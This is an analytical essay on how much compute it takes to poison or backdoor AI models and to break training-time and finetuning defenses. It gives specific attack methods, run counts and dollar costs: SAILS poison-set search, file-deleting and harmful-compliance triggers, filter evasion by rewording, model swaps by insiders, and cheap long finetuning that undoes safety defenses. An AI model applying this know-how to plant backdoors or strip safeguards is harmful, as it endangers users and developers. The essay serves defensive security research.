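An insider who rehearses an attack on the company's own computers doesn't pay for the compute. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final training of released models. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data and similar work. One percent of that is $45 million, more than four times the budget of a standard state operation. The insider is limited instead by how much compute they can use before a colleague asks what it is for.

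Some insiders can avoid the defense altogether by changing the pipeline. Someone who can add data after the filters have run doesn't need to get past them, although a defense built into the training itself, like the one from Geiping and colleagues, would still apply. Someone who can edit the training code can switch off that defense too. An attacker can also train a poisoned copy of the model elsewhere and replace the real one with it, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. This might take only some finetuning if the attacker starts from a stolen copy of the model. A training-time defense can't stop a swap, no matter how many trial training runs an attacker would otherwise need to beat it.

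Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. Most post-training data is private, so outsiders usually can't reach it, but they suspect developers check it less carefully than web text. They think someone with access to the post-training systems could install a backdoor using simple, published techniques.

There is some evidence that insiders misuse this kind of access. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, notes that insiders face lower barriers to poisoning a model. Its examples include alleged sabotage by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance said in 2024 that it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with a research project's training runs, and that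 its commercial models were unaffected. The report's other cases involve trade secrets. These cases make insider attacks on training plausible, but none is a known example of an employee planting a backdoor.

Developers don't seem well prepared for a skilled insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

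### How defenders of the cost argument reply

Part of the insider argument has little to do with cost. Someone who can replace the finished model would defeat any training-time defense, even one with a mathematical proof that no poison can get past it. That is a good reason to sign checkpoints and restrict who can edit the training code, but not to prefer an unbreakable defense over one that is expensive to break. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* assumes an infinitely thorough adversary, but still accepts that researchers have to put reasonable constraints on the attacker, and places tampering with a model's parameters or data pipeline outside the scope of the defenses it covers. The insiders who matter for the cost argument still have to get poison past the defense, but can rehearse the attack more cheaply than an outsider.

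Those insiders risk leaving evidence, because rehearsals on a company's computers show up in job records and usage accounts. Larger runs are harder to explain. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that insiders can't alter, and note that an insider who gets caught may face prosecution. This should discourage an employee from doing hundreds of large runs. The logs would do much less to expose a $54 finetuning run, which looks like any other small experiment.

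The argument that heavy compute use would expose an attacker is also weaker against states. A series of training runs the size of Grok 4's would be hard to hide completely, because each uses as much electricity as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. But the victim can't see into a foreign government's data center, and rehearsing an attack there would look much like training an ordinary model. States do worry about someone tracing an attack back to them, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, but that risk comes mainly from planting the poison and exists with or without an expensive defense.

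A defense can also be useful without stopping the most capable attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels, each meant to protect against the attacker tier of the same number. The third level includes programs to detect malicious insiders. The fourth and fifth include measures such as isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and companies may need government help to reach them. A company that can manage only the third level still gets protection from criminal syndicates, and a poisoning defense that only a state has the resources to break is useful in the same way.

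Even a state has to choose its targets, so the cost of rehearsing can affect how often it attacks, as long as the victim also guards cheaper routes such as bribery. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leading states can carry out more than 100 operations a year with budgets of up to $10 million, but only a handful of their highest priorities get close to $1 billion. Raising the cost of the cheapest attack from $5 million to $50 million would make it much harder for a determined state to poison dozens of models, though it wouldn't stop that state from poisoning one.

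## How many victim-scale runs an attack really needs

A top-priority state operation could pay for ten practice runs on a mid-sized model but not for a hundred, so who can afford an attack depends heavily on $N$, the number of runs it takes. The case for expensive-to-break defenses is strongest if $N$ is large and every run has to be as big as the victim's own. Muhamed and colleagues tested both conditions on finetuned language models. They needed hundreds of runs to build a strong attack from a handful of poisoned examples, but most of those runs could be small. Their victim models had no defense, so the results are only indirect evidence of how much compute it takes to break one.

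### What more runs buy

The team finetuned a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, with eight billion parameters. They used three settings:

- **Refusal:** the backdoor described earlier, which a date phrase triggers.
- **Command:** the same phrase makes the model answer with a computer command that deletes files.
- **Compliance:** a passphrase makes the model agree to harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

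The poison budgets were four, five and two examples, mixed with 100 or 200 clean ones. The attacker picked these examples from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates and controlled nothing else. One run means finetuning the model on the clean data plus one candidate set of poison examples, then measuring how well the backdoor works.

SAILS, the team's search method, uses its first 500 runs to test random sets. The results train a small text model, the scorer, to predict how well a set will work. In each round, the scorer ranks half a million sets, and the attacker tests ten of them in real runs, eight from the top and two chosen at random. Those results train the scorer further, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The attacker keeps the set that did best in a real run, so a bad prediction wastes a run but doesn't determine the final choice.

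The table gives the attack success rates. Gradient-based ranking estimates each example's effect from the model's internals, and the attacker then tests the sets with the highest estimates.

| How the attacker chooses | Runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random set, untested | 0 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Gradient-based ranking | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
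| Gradient-based ranking | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of many random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| SAILS | 3,000 | 78% | 91% | 74% | 81% |

Testing 1,500 random sets raises the average from 24% to 56%, and using the same number of runs more cleverly raises it to 77%. Another 1,500 runs add only four points. The scorer improved little after about 500 random sets. The number of runs needed also varies a lot with the attacker's goal. For the refusal backdoor, the best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%, the same as an average, untested random set for the command backdoor.

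So an attack has no single $N$. It depends on the success rate the attacker will settle for. If a fraction $q$ of all candidate sets are good enough, the chance that $n$ random tests include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

The team also tested a shopping agent, a model that browses a simulated online store. The backdoor was meant to make the agent buy one expensive pair of sneakers whenever a user asked for sneakers. Most random pairs of poisoned examples did nothing, but about one in twenty ($q = 0.05$) succeeded at least 66% of the time, so 59 random tests give a 95% chance of finding such a pair. The best of 750 random pairs succeeded 84% of the time, and a scorer trained on those 750 results found one that reached 91%. An attacker satisfied with 66% could have stopped after a small fraction of the 750 runs.

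The team measured how success varied with the number of runs in more detail on SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model that takes about a minute per run. Gradient-based ranking reached 36% with ten runs. Random search leveled off at about 44%, however many sets the attacker tested. SAILS reached 68% after about 370 runs. The highest result, 74%, came from training another language model to write the poisoned examples, using the outcomes of about 6,500 real runs as its reward. The last six percentage points took more than 6,000 extra runs. An appendix to the paper gives about 1,070 runs for the 68% result rather than 370, so SAILS may need about a sixth as many runs as the highest-scoring method, rather than an eighteenth.

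A larger victim model doesn't necessarily require a larger $N$. The team also attacked Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial finetuning service that gave them no access to the model's internals. With a budget of 200 runs and two poisoned examples, SAILS reached 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random pairs. Each run took only about ten minutes because the victim was finetuning on 202 examples rather than training the model from scratch. The compute an attacker needs depends on the size of the victim's training run, which can be small even when the model is large.

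All of these counts come from attackers with very small poison budgets. The team chose the smallest number of poisoned examples at which the attack worked, because the choice of examples matters most there. In the larger version of the experiment, the attack never worked with four or fewer examples, and success rose sharply with more. An attacker who could add a few more examples might need to search much less.

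### Replacing large runs with small ones

Those Llama results come from small runs of about three minutes each on one graphics processor. A full-size run took about 40 minutes and used 900 to 1,000 clean examples, five to nine poisoned examples and twice as many passes through the data. Muhamed and colleagues trained the scorer on about 1,500 small runs, used it to rank sets for the full-size version, and checked only ten of those sets with full-size runs.

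| How the attacker chooses | Small runs | Full runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten random sets | 0 | 10 | 29% | 35% | 37% |
| Best of 120 random sets | 0 | 120 | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| SAILS | about 1,500 | about 10 | 80% | 69% | 58% |

To compare budgets that mix small and large runs, it helps to convert everything into full-run equivalents:

$$N_{\text{eq}} = N_{\text{full}} + N_{\text{small}} \times \frac{C_{\text{small}}}{C_{\text{full}}} = 10 + 1{,}500 \times \frac{3}{40} = 122.5.$$

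The small runs take 75 GPU-hours and the full runs take just under 7, for a total of about 82. Doing all 1,500 runs at full size would take 1,000 GPU-hours, about twelve times as much. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the mixed search costs roughly $160 and the full-size search costs $2,000. An amateur with RAND's lowest budget of $1,000 could pay for only the mixed search.

These timings cover training and measuring the model's loss on the backdoor behavior. The team measured the attack success rate by having the model write out its answers, which raises the time for a full run from 40 minutes to about three hours. The attacker can choose among sets by loss and measure success once, at the end, so the slower measurement adds only a few hours to the total.

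The row for 120 random sets is the fairest comparison because it used about the same amount of compute. SAILS beat it by 22 points on refusal, 20 on command and 10 on compliance. The 10-point gap overstates the value of the small runs for compliance, though, because a gradient-based search reached 56% there with ten full runs and no small ones. Nobody ran SAILS with 1,500 full-size runs, so the twelvefold saving in compute may have come with some loss of attack success.

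A more important limit on the transfer result is that the small runs used less data and training time but finetuned the same eight-billion-parameter model as the full runs. An attacker who wanted to poison a model during pretraining would also need a stand-in with fewer parameters, and Muhamed and colleagues didn't test pretraining.

One complete search at the small scale takes an estimated 76 GPU-hours, or $75 to $150. The experiments in the paper used 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours, and unreported exploratory work roughly doubled that, so the whole project cost $10,000 to $32,000 at the same prices. Much of that money went on comparisons that an attacker would skip, but anyone inventing a method also has to pay for the versions that fail. Someone who runs the published code pays only for the final search.

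### The victims had no defense

Muhamed and colleagues say they didn't test their poisons against active defenses, so the $75 to $150 is the price of a strong attack on an undefended finetune. Neither that price nor the 1,500 runs is evidence of how expensive training-time defenses are to break.

A defense makes each run longer, which is easy to include in the estimate. It may also change $N$, which is much harder to predict. Suppose one set in twenty works against an undefended victim, but only one in 2,000 works against a defended one. Random search would then take a hundred times as many runs. The increase might be smaller for SAILS, because its scorer can learn from failures. On the refusal task, 82% of random sets had a success rate of zero, but the scorer could still distinguish them because the team trained it on the loss. If a defense made the losses of failed sets similar too, the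 scorer would have little to learn from. But a defense might also leave the fraction of working sets almost unchanged, in which case the attacker would need extra compute only for the longer runs.

Some attackers have beaten defenses without rehearsing against them. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, studied defenders who try to erase backdoors from a finished image classifier by finetuning it on a small set of clean images. These defenses act after training, but the result also matters for defenses that act during it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that clean images can correct the model only where there are enough of them, so they optimized their triggers to put poisoned images where clean data is sparse. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, their attack still succeeded 88% of the time after the defense they considered strongest, while none of the six other attacks in their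 main comparison succeeded more than 14% of the time.

Preparing the trigger took 162 minutes, compared with less than a minute for attacks that use a fixed pattern. Nearly all of the attack's compute went to this optimization ($C_{\text{opt}}$), which never ran the defense, so there were no defended rehearsals. An attacker who understands why a defense works may not need to find its weak points by trial and error.

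### Approximations, reuse and easier targets

Gradient-based ranking is the most obvious way to avoid training runs. The attacker scores each example by how closely the direction in which it would move the model's parameters matches the direction that would strengthen the backdoor, then ranks whole sets by their total scores. This takes far less compute than training on every set.

The method also works rather poorly. In the full-size experiments, the best single version of it averaged 38% with ten runs, while the best of ten random sets averaged 34%. An attacker who somehow knew which version to use in each setting could have averaged 49%. In the small compliance setting, several well-known versions scored 0%, while an average random set scored 28%.

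Muhamed and colleagues found two reasons. First, the scores of individual examples are inaccurate. They compared the ranking from TRAK, a widely used version of the method, with the measured effect of each example on its own. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance. Second, examples interact, which no sum of individual scores can capture. On the refusal task, the four examples that did best individually reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best one reached 0%. A set that the team built up one example at a time, using real runs to test each addition, reached 76%. Exact gradients through all of training would fix the inaccurate scores, but each one takes several runs' worth of compute.

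A poisoning attack can sometimes be about as effective without retraining the victim. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such attack, Beta Poisoning, which lowers a classifier's accuracy. The paper tested it on linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks. On one trained to tell frogs from ships, the standard two-level attack took 16,851 seconds and Beta Poisoning took about nine, with comparable damage. On a different type of linear classifier trained on the same images, Beta Poisoning was 6 to 17 times faster. Measuring only the standard attack would therefore overestimate the time needed to poison these classifiers, in one case by a factor of almost 2,000. Simple filters later caught Beta Poisoning, so these results don't show that such a fast attack can also get past a defense.

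An attacker can also spread the compute for one preparation over many victims. Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets that they had optimized for Llama 3 and tried them on nine other models, alongside ten random sets. The best optimized set beat the best random one in 16 of 27 comparisons, when chance would give 13 or 14. Some of the differences were tiny, such as a loss of 0.590 against 0.591, but the optimized sets did better in all three settings on Llama 3.1, the model most closely related to Llama 3. Even with reuse, finding the best of the ten sets for each victim takes ten runs on that victim.

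Wang and colleagues had more success using triggers prepared on one image model to poison a larger model from the same family. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended model and 56% after the strongest defense. They say the same trigger generator will work on other architectures at negligible extra cost. If reuse is that easy, the relevant comparison is between a victim's value and the attack's cost per victim. The Llama results suggest that attackers can't count on such reuse with language models unless the victims are very similar.

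The choice of target also makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, trying to get each of 100 plane images classified as each of the nine other categories, and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were close to it: 59% worked every time, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time. An attacker who can use any image can pick an easy one and may not need to search further, but the job may be much harder if one particular image has to be misclassified.

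Finding the easy targets also takes compute. Xu and colleagues used 100 clean training runs to sort CIFAR-10 images by vulnerability, though another of their measures needs only the parameters of a trained clean model. They assume throughout that attackers know the victim's architecture and training data, and warn that success drops severely when attackers prepare on a stand-in instead.

### Poisons that need no rehearsal

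Some attacks need no victim-scale runs, even without these savings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes poisons that nobody optimized. The documents followed a fixed template, and the researchers scattered them at random through the training data. At every model size, 250 of them taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

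The researchers pretrained 72 models, but an attacker who reads the result doesn't have to train any. Similarly, when the researchers poisoned the finetuning data for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

These backdoors were simple, though. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes them as designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model was much smaller than frontier models. The original team also found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. An attacker who wants complicated behavior that survives later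 training may well have to do trial runs first, but there is no evidence yet on how many.

The zero-run case matters because a rational attacker uses the cheapest method that works:

$$C_{\text{attack}} = \min_{m \,\in\, M_d} C_m,$$

where $M_d$ is the set of methods that succeed often enough against the defended victim. If an unoptimized poison belongs to that set, the attacker's computing bill is close to zero. It makes no difference that a more sophisticated attack would take 1,500 runs.

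A defense therefore has to stop unoptimized poisons before it matters how much compute a sophisticated attacker would need to break it. One version of Geiping and colleagues' defense, for example, usually failed to stop a visible logo used as a trigger, so an attacker willing to use one would have little reason to rehearse against it. A defense also has to stop unoptimized poisons at realistic poison budgets, and a defender who tests against four random examples learns little about an attacker who can plant 250.

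### Whether small defended models predict large ones

Once a defense stops the unoptimized poisons, the cost of breaking it depends mostly on how well small models can stand in for the victim. The mid-sized video model cost about $18 million to train, so an attack that took 1,500 victim-scale runs would cost $27 billion, which is beyond any attacker. If small defended models costing a hundredth as much predicted the results well, the attacker could instead use 1,500 small runs and ten full ones. Together these would cost as much as 25 full runs, or $450 million, which is within the budget of a top-priority state operation.

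Most of the remaining cost in that example is $180 million for the ten full-size checks and $270 million for the small runs. If the small runs were even cheaper, the checks would make up nearly all of the cost, and the attacker would be tempted to skip them. The shopping-agent experiment gives some idea of how much less effective the attack would then be. The paper lists success rates of 67% to 91% for nine of the scorer's top ten picks. An attacker who used one of these nine at random would have averaged 79%. In that experiment, though, the scorer was trained on runs of the same size as the victim's, on the same model and without a defense.

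An attack prepared on a small stand-in may work less well against a defended model. Wang and colleagues prepared their attack with five stand-in classifiers, ranging from 262,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Against undefended victims, the attacks from all five succeeded more than 99% of the time. After one finetuning defense, the attack from the largest stand-in still worked 79% of the time, while the attack from the smallest worked only 13% of the time. After another defense, the figures were 87% and 44%. A third defense hardly affected any of the attacks. An attacker who tested the stand-ins only on undefended victims would have missed these differences, and a researcher who estimated an attack's compute needs that way would have underestimated them.

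To test whether a poison set's effect on small defended models predicts its effect on large ones, researchers could train defended models of both sizes on each set in a collection. Some sets should be random, and others should come from a search on the small models, since an attacker would use those. Each set would need several runs at each size to separate real differences from luck. Training undefended models of both sizes on the same sets would show whether the defense makes prediction harder.

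An overall correlation between the small and large results wouldn't be enough. TRAK's rank correlation of 0.52 on the refusal task looks respectable, but none of its top five examples were among the five that really worked best. The attacker tests only the sets at the top of the ranking, so accuracy there is what counts. Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise. Let $R(S)$ be how well set $S$ works on the large defended model, and $\hat{R}(S)$ be the prediction from small ones. If the attacker checks a shortlist $A$ of the highest-ranked sets and keeps the best, the loss compared with the best candidate is at most

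$$R(S_{\text{best}}) - R(S_{\text{out}}) \;\le\; \big[R(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat{R}(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ + \min_{S \in A} \big[\hat{R}(S) - R(S)\big]_+.$$

Here $S_{\text{best}}$ is the best candidate set, $S_{\text{out}}$ is the set the attacker ends up with, and $[x]_+$ is the larger of $x$ and zero. The first term is how much the small models underrate the best set. The second is the smallest amount by which they overrate any set on the shortlist. Suppose the best set actually works 80% of the time but the small models predict 60%, and they overrate one of the shortlisted sets by only five percentage points. The attacker will then end up with a set that works at least 55% of the time.

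Researchers would need to measure these two errors at several model sizes, because no one can afford to train a hundred frontier models for an experiment. If the errors stayed small as the gap between stand-in and victim grew, a defender should assume that an attack takes a few dozen full-run equivalents or fewer. If the errors grew quickly, the attacker would have to do most of the searching at full size, and the much higher estimates would be more accurate.

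## Whether a measured attack cost stays high

Every run count so far describes an attack that somebody has tried. But a developer who relies on a defense because breaking it takes a lot of compute needs to know that no attack would take much less, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Let $C^*$ be the compute that the cheapest successful attack on a defense requires. If one team breaks the defense with 1,000 victim-scale runs, $C^*$ is at most 1,000 runs. If a second team breaks it with 200, the bound drops to 200. If a third team spends 5,000 runs on another method and fails, the bound is still 200. The failure suggests only that this method, as that team used it, needs more than 5,000 runs. It helps to split the possible methods into those that people have tried and those they haven't:

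$$C^* = \min\left(\min_{m \,\in\, \text{tried}} C_m,\;\; \min_{m \,\in\, \text{untried}} C_m\right).$$

We can learn a lot about the first term from experiments, but very little about the second. Barring mistakes, the best known upper bound on the compute an attack needs can fall over time but can't rise. Failed attacks are still evidence, and they are stronger evidence when many skilled people have tried varied methods with large budgets.

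Cryptographers have better grounds for expecting attacks to keep requiring a lot of computation. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme with little computation could also use little computation to solve a particular mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. Within its model, the proof covers every method of attack, including future ones. It still assumes that the mathematical problem is hard, but cryptographers state that assumption precisely, and mathematicians have worked publicly on the best-known problems for decades.

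A cryptographer can also get a large safety margin with little extra computation, because each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost none for the key's owner. In poisoning, a defense that doubles the victim's training time only doubles the compute needed for each victim-scale rehearsal. Any further protection has to come from a larger $N$, and none of the defenses discussed below has a proof that $N$ is large.

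### What the theorems on bounded attackers cover

Earlier work had proved that small but damaging changes to training data exist in many settings, without giving a fast way to find them. That left some hope that the search would be too hard for any realistic attacker. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) asked whether this kind of hardness could protect learning as it protects cryptography, and their answer is mostly discouraging for defenders.

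In their setting, the victim draws $m$ training examples independently and feeds them to a deterministic learner, one that always produces the same model from the same data. The attacker wants the finished model to have some bad property $B$, such as misclassifying one particular image. $B$ must already occur with some constant probability without an attack, but that probability can be small, say 1 in 1,000. Under the theorem, an attacker can then raise the probability of $B$ to nearly 1 by replacing on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ examples with other, correctly labeled ones. The attack runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

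Coin tosses illustrate why so few changes are enough. Suppose the bad event is getting at least 5,050 heads in 10,000 fair tosses, which happens about 16% of the time. Someone who may turn over 150 coins can raise that chance to roughly 98%, because nearly every sequence already has at least 4,900 heads. Training data has the same structure, but it is much harder to tell which examples to change. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody developed a method for finding them in polynomial time, using the learner as a black box that the attacker can run on chosen data.

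The theorem holds for any deterministic learner, including a deterministic training procedure with a defense built in, so no such defense can make this kind of attack exponentially hard. But polynomial costs can still differ enormously, and each use of the black box is a complete training run. Geiping and colleagues reported a defended run of a little over four hours. At that length and two dollars per GPU-hour, an attack on a dataset of $m$ = 50,000 images would cost about $420,000 if it needed $m$ runs and about $21 billion if it needed $m^2$. A criminal syndicate could afford the first, but no attacker in RAND's tiers could afford the second. The dispute over expensive defenses is about factors of ten or a thousand, which the theorem doesn't settle.

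The theorem's conditions also exclude much of what poisoners do. A model trained on clean data has practically no chance of deleting files whenever it reads a secret phrase, so the theorem gives an attacker no way to create that backdoor. The theorem is more relevant to attacks that make a model misread one image or perform badly overall. It requires an attacker who can replace examples chosen from the whole dataset, and someone who can only publish a few web pages doesn't have that much access. $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ is about 224, before any constant factor, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who can plant only four examples. Most real training is also random, and the theorem applies to random training only if the attacker knows the random choices.

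*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later relaxed one of these conditions for a different kind of attack, which changes a trained model's inputs. It gives attacks that run in polynomial time even when the initial chance of an error shrinks as the inputs get larger, provided it shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial.

Computational hardness can protect a classifier in principle. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a learning task in which an attacker with unlimited compute can fool the classifier with small changes to its inputs, but a polynomial-time attacker can't unless they break standard cryptographic assumptions. However, the result applies to altered inputs in one specially designed task, and it doesn't protect an ordinary neural network against poisoned training data.

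### Attackers who adapted to poisoning defenses

Without a theorem, a defender has to judge a claim about how much compute an attack needs by how hard people have tried to refute it. Two defenses from 2026 came with adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew a great deal about the defense but used very little compute.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a filter for datasets of images paired with text. They reasoned that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples all push it in the same direction, which often leaves patterns across the dataset. For instance, the same phrase may accompany unrelated images, or similar-looking images may have texts with little in common. The filter measures six such patterns with publicly available models, ranks the examples by each, and removes those that look suspicious in several rankings. Across 19 attack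 configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

The team then gave an attacker complete knowledge of the filter. The attacker could vary the wording of the poisoned texts, alter the images so they fit in better with their neighbors, or both. The table shows attack success rates without and with the filter for three published attacks, averaged over three training runs.

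| Version of the attack | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP++ | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.46% → 1.55% | 87.40% → 4.20% | 94.33% → 0.67% |
| Two wordings | 33.88% → 16.49% | 86.47% → 4.20% | 95.39% → 0.67% |
| Eight wordings and altered images | 17.28% → 30.26% | 9.27% → 9.60% | 2.39% → 0.94% |

Using two wordings instead of one raised the Text-Guided Backdoor's success after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%, about half of what the same attack achieved with no filter. The filter caught every poisoned example in the original attack but only 12.67% of the reworded ones. Results for this attack vary a lot between training runs (the 16.49% has a standard deviation of 8.15 points), so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Some other versions did better, including the one in the last row.

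The other two attacks are more encouraging for the defender. Rewording hardly helped them, and altering the images made these attacks much weaker even without the filter. This fits Li and colleagues' idea that hiding the patterns also weakens the poison, though they add that some successful adaptation might avoid the trade-off.

None of these adaptations required much compute. The team reports no compute figure for the rewording, but it doesn't involve training the victim's model. Altering the images took 40 optimization steps with two restarts, using the same public model that the filter uses. The attacker didn't search for the version that best evaded the filter. The filter's two main stages took roughly 30 to 55 minutes on datasets of about 100,000 examples, so testing 200 versions on one processor at $2 an hour would cost $200 to $360. Because the filter runs before training, the attacker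 would need to train the victim's model only to check the most promising versions. The experiment therefore puts a low upper bound on the cost of partly evading the filter with the Text-Guided Backdoor. It also shows that a few inexpensive attempts failed with BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a small side branch to an image classifier and train both parts together. A backdoor trigger is usually a simple, repeated pattern, so the side branch learns it quickly. Extra terms in the loss push the two parts to learn different things, and after training the defender removes the side branch and the backdoor with it. Across ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the defense cut the average attack success rate from 94.54% to 0.44%.

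The team tried three adaptive attacks, and the defense cut the success rate of each to below 2%. The rate fell from 99.99% to 0% for an attack that made the poisoned images slower to learn, from 99.84% to 0.01% for one that kept the side branch from learning the trigger, and from 80.84% to 1.90% for one that made poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the model.

These drops are impressive, but the attacker prepared each set of triggers on a surrogate trained for only 10 epochs, while the victim trained for 200. The surrogate therefore made a twentieth as many passes through the data as the victim, not counting the extra steps for optimizing the triggers. The team timed a defended run on a similar CIFAR-10 classifier at about 22 minutes. At that speed, simulating the victim's full training 200 times would take 74 GPU-hours and cost about $150, so even an amateur could afford a far more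 thorough attack than any of the three.

It is also unclear how much of the drop the defense caused. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to triggers tuned on one model carrying over poorly to a newly trained one. If so, the same triggers might also have done badly against a newly trained model with no defense, which the comparison doesn't include. The usual remedy is to prepare the poison on several surrogate models. Until someone tests that with the defense switched on, the 0% result applies only to an attacker with a very small compute budget.

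### What happened to cost claims about malicious finetuning

Outsiders have not had time to test either defense thoroughly. Defenses against malicious finetuning have a longer record, and their designers also argue that an attacker would need too much training to get past them. The comparison is imperfect, because a finetuning attacker has the finished model and can keep training it until the attack works, whereas a poisoner can learn whether a candidate works only by rehearsing.

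TAR, a 2024 method from Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates 64-step finetuning attacks while it trains the safeguard. The team tested it against up to 26 attacks, most of which used 500 steps. On multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, an unprotected model scored 70.5%, and guessing would score 25%. After the attacks, the model protected by TAR scored 35.2% on average, compared with 61.3% for the best earlier method. The team acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some learning rates and against finetuning that updates only a small set of added parameters.

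Later researchers got different results without using much more compute. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues recount that Qi and colleagues had overturned conclusions about TAR and another defense by changing factors such as the random seed, the training software or the finetuning data. They then tested the effect of simply training for longer. They applied six defenses, not including TAR, to four language models of seven or eight billion parameters. Each attack ran for 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They used three learning rates and included an undefended copy of each model for comparison, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them on defended models.

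In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest was only 0.022, so the defense didn't always collapse. It did collapse on Llama 3.1, where, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. In some other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that was also less capable. One defense, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the model Zephyr, but that version of Zephyr was much less capable than the original even before the attack.

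Assuming the examples averaged 500 tokens, one of these attacks would process 13.5 million tokens and cost about $1.50 at the prices used earlier. The defenses that failed were therefore never expensive to break, at least on models of this size. VAA succeeded on Zephyr, but Zloczower and colleagues note that they can't tell whether it would survive a longer attack, a doubt that applies to any failed attack. They ran each attack with a single random seed on one dataset, so individual results could change.

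An attacker may also be able to avoid finetuning altogether. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used methods that involve no finetuning against models protected by TAR and one other defense. Attack success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The number of finetuning steps needed to break a defense means little if an attacker can succeed without finetuning, just as the number of victim-scale runs needed to optimize a poison means little if an unoptimized one works.

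Defenders have improved their methods too. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which simulates 300-step attacks. Simulating a new attack for every update would be too slow, so PATCHER records how an attack moved the model's parameters and reuses that movement for 1,000 updates, training the model to stay safe when the movement is added to its parameters. The researchers tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 2,000-step attacks that mixed harmful examples with ordinary math problems. The table gives attack success rates on one set of harmful requests.

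| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also used to train the defense | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this test, but a rival team ran the test, using a much smaller model than the original study did. PATCHER withstood attacks more than six times as long as those used in its training, so a longer attack doesn't always succeed. But its advantage nearly vanished when the attacker switched to Toxic-DPO data, which takes hardly any extra compute, and it weakened as the attacker used more examples.

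The paper's theory suggests why matching the attacker's training length would help only up to a point. The defender wants to update the model in whatever direction makes it safest after the attack, but can only estimate that direction. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error in the estimate is at most approximately

$$\eta\, a\, n_{\text{real}} + \eta\, b\, (n_{\text{real}} - n_{\text{sim}}).$$

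Here $n_{\text{real}}$ is the number of steps in the real attack and $n_{\text{sim}}$ is the number in the simulated one. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on how quickly the losses and their gradients change. Simulating longer attacks shrinks the second term toward zero, but the first keeps growing with the length of the real attack. The theory therefore gives the defender less assurance the longer an attacker trains, although it doesn't prove that a long enough attack will succeed, because this is only an upper bound on the error.

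The record is a reason to expect early cost estimates for poisoning defenses to fall too, but it is weaker evidence of how far they will fall. This is because a thousand more rehearsals against a large model could cost a poisoner billions of dollars, while a thousand more finetuning steps cost a finetuning attacker well under a dollar.

### How long a tenfold advantage lasts

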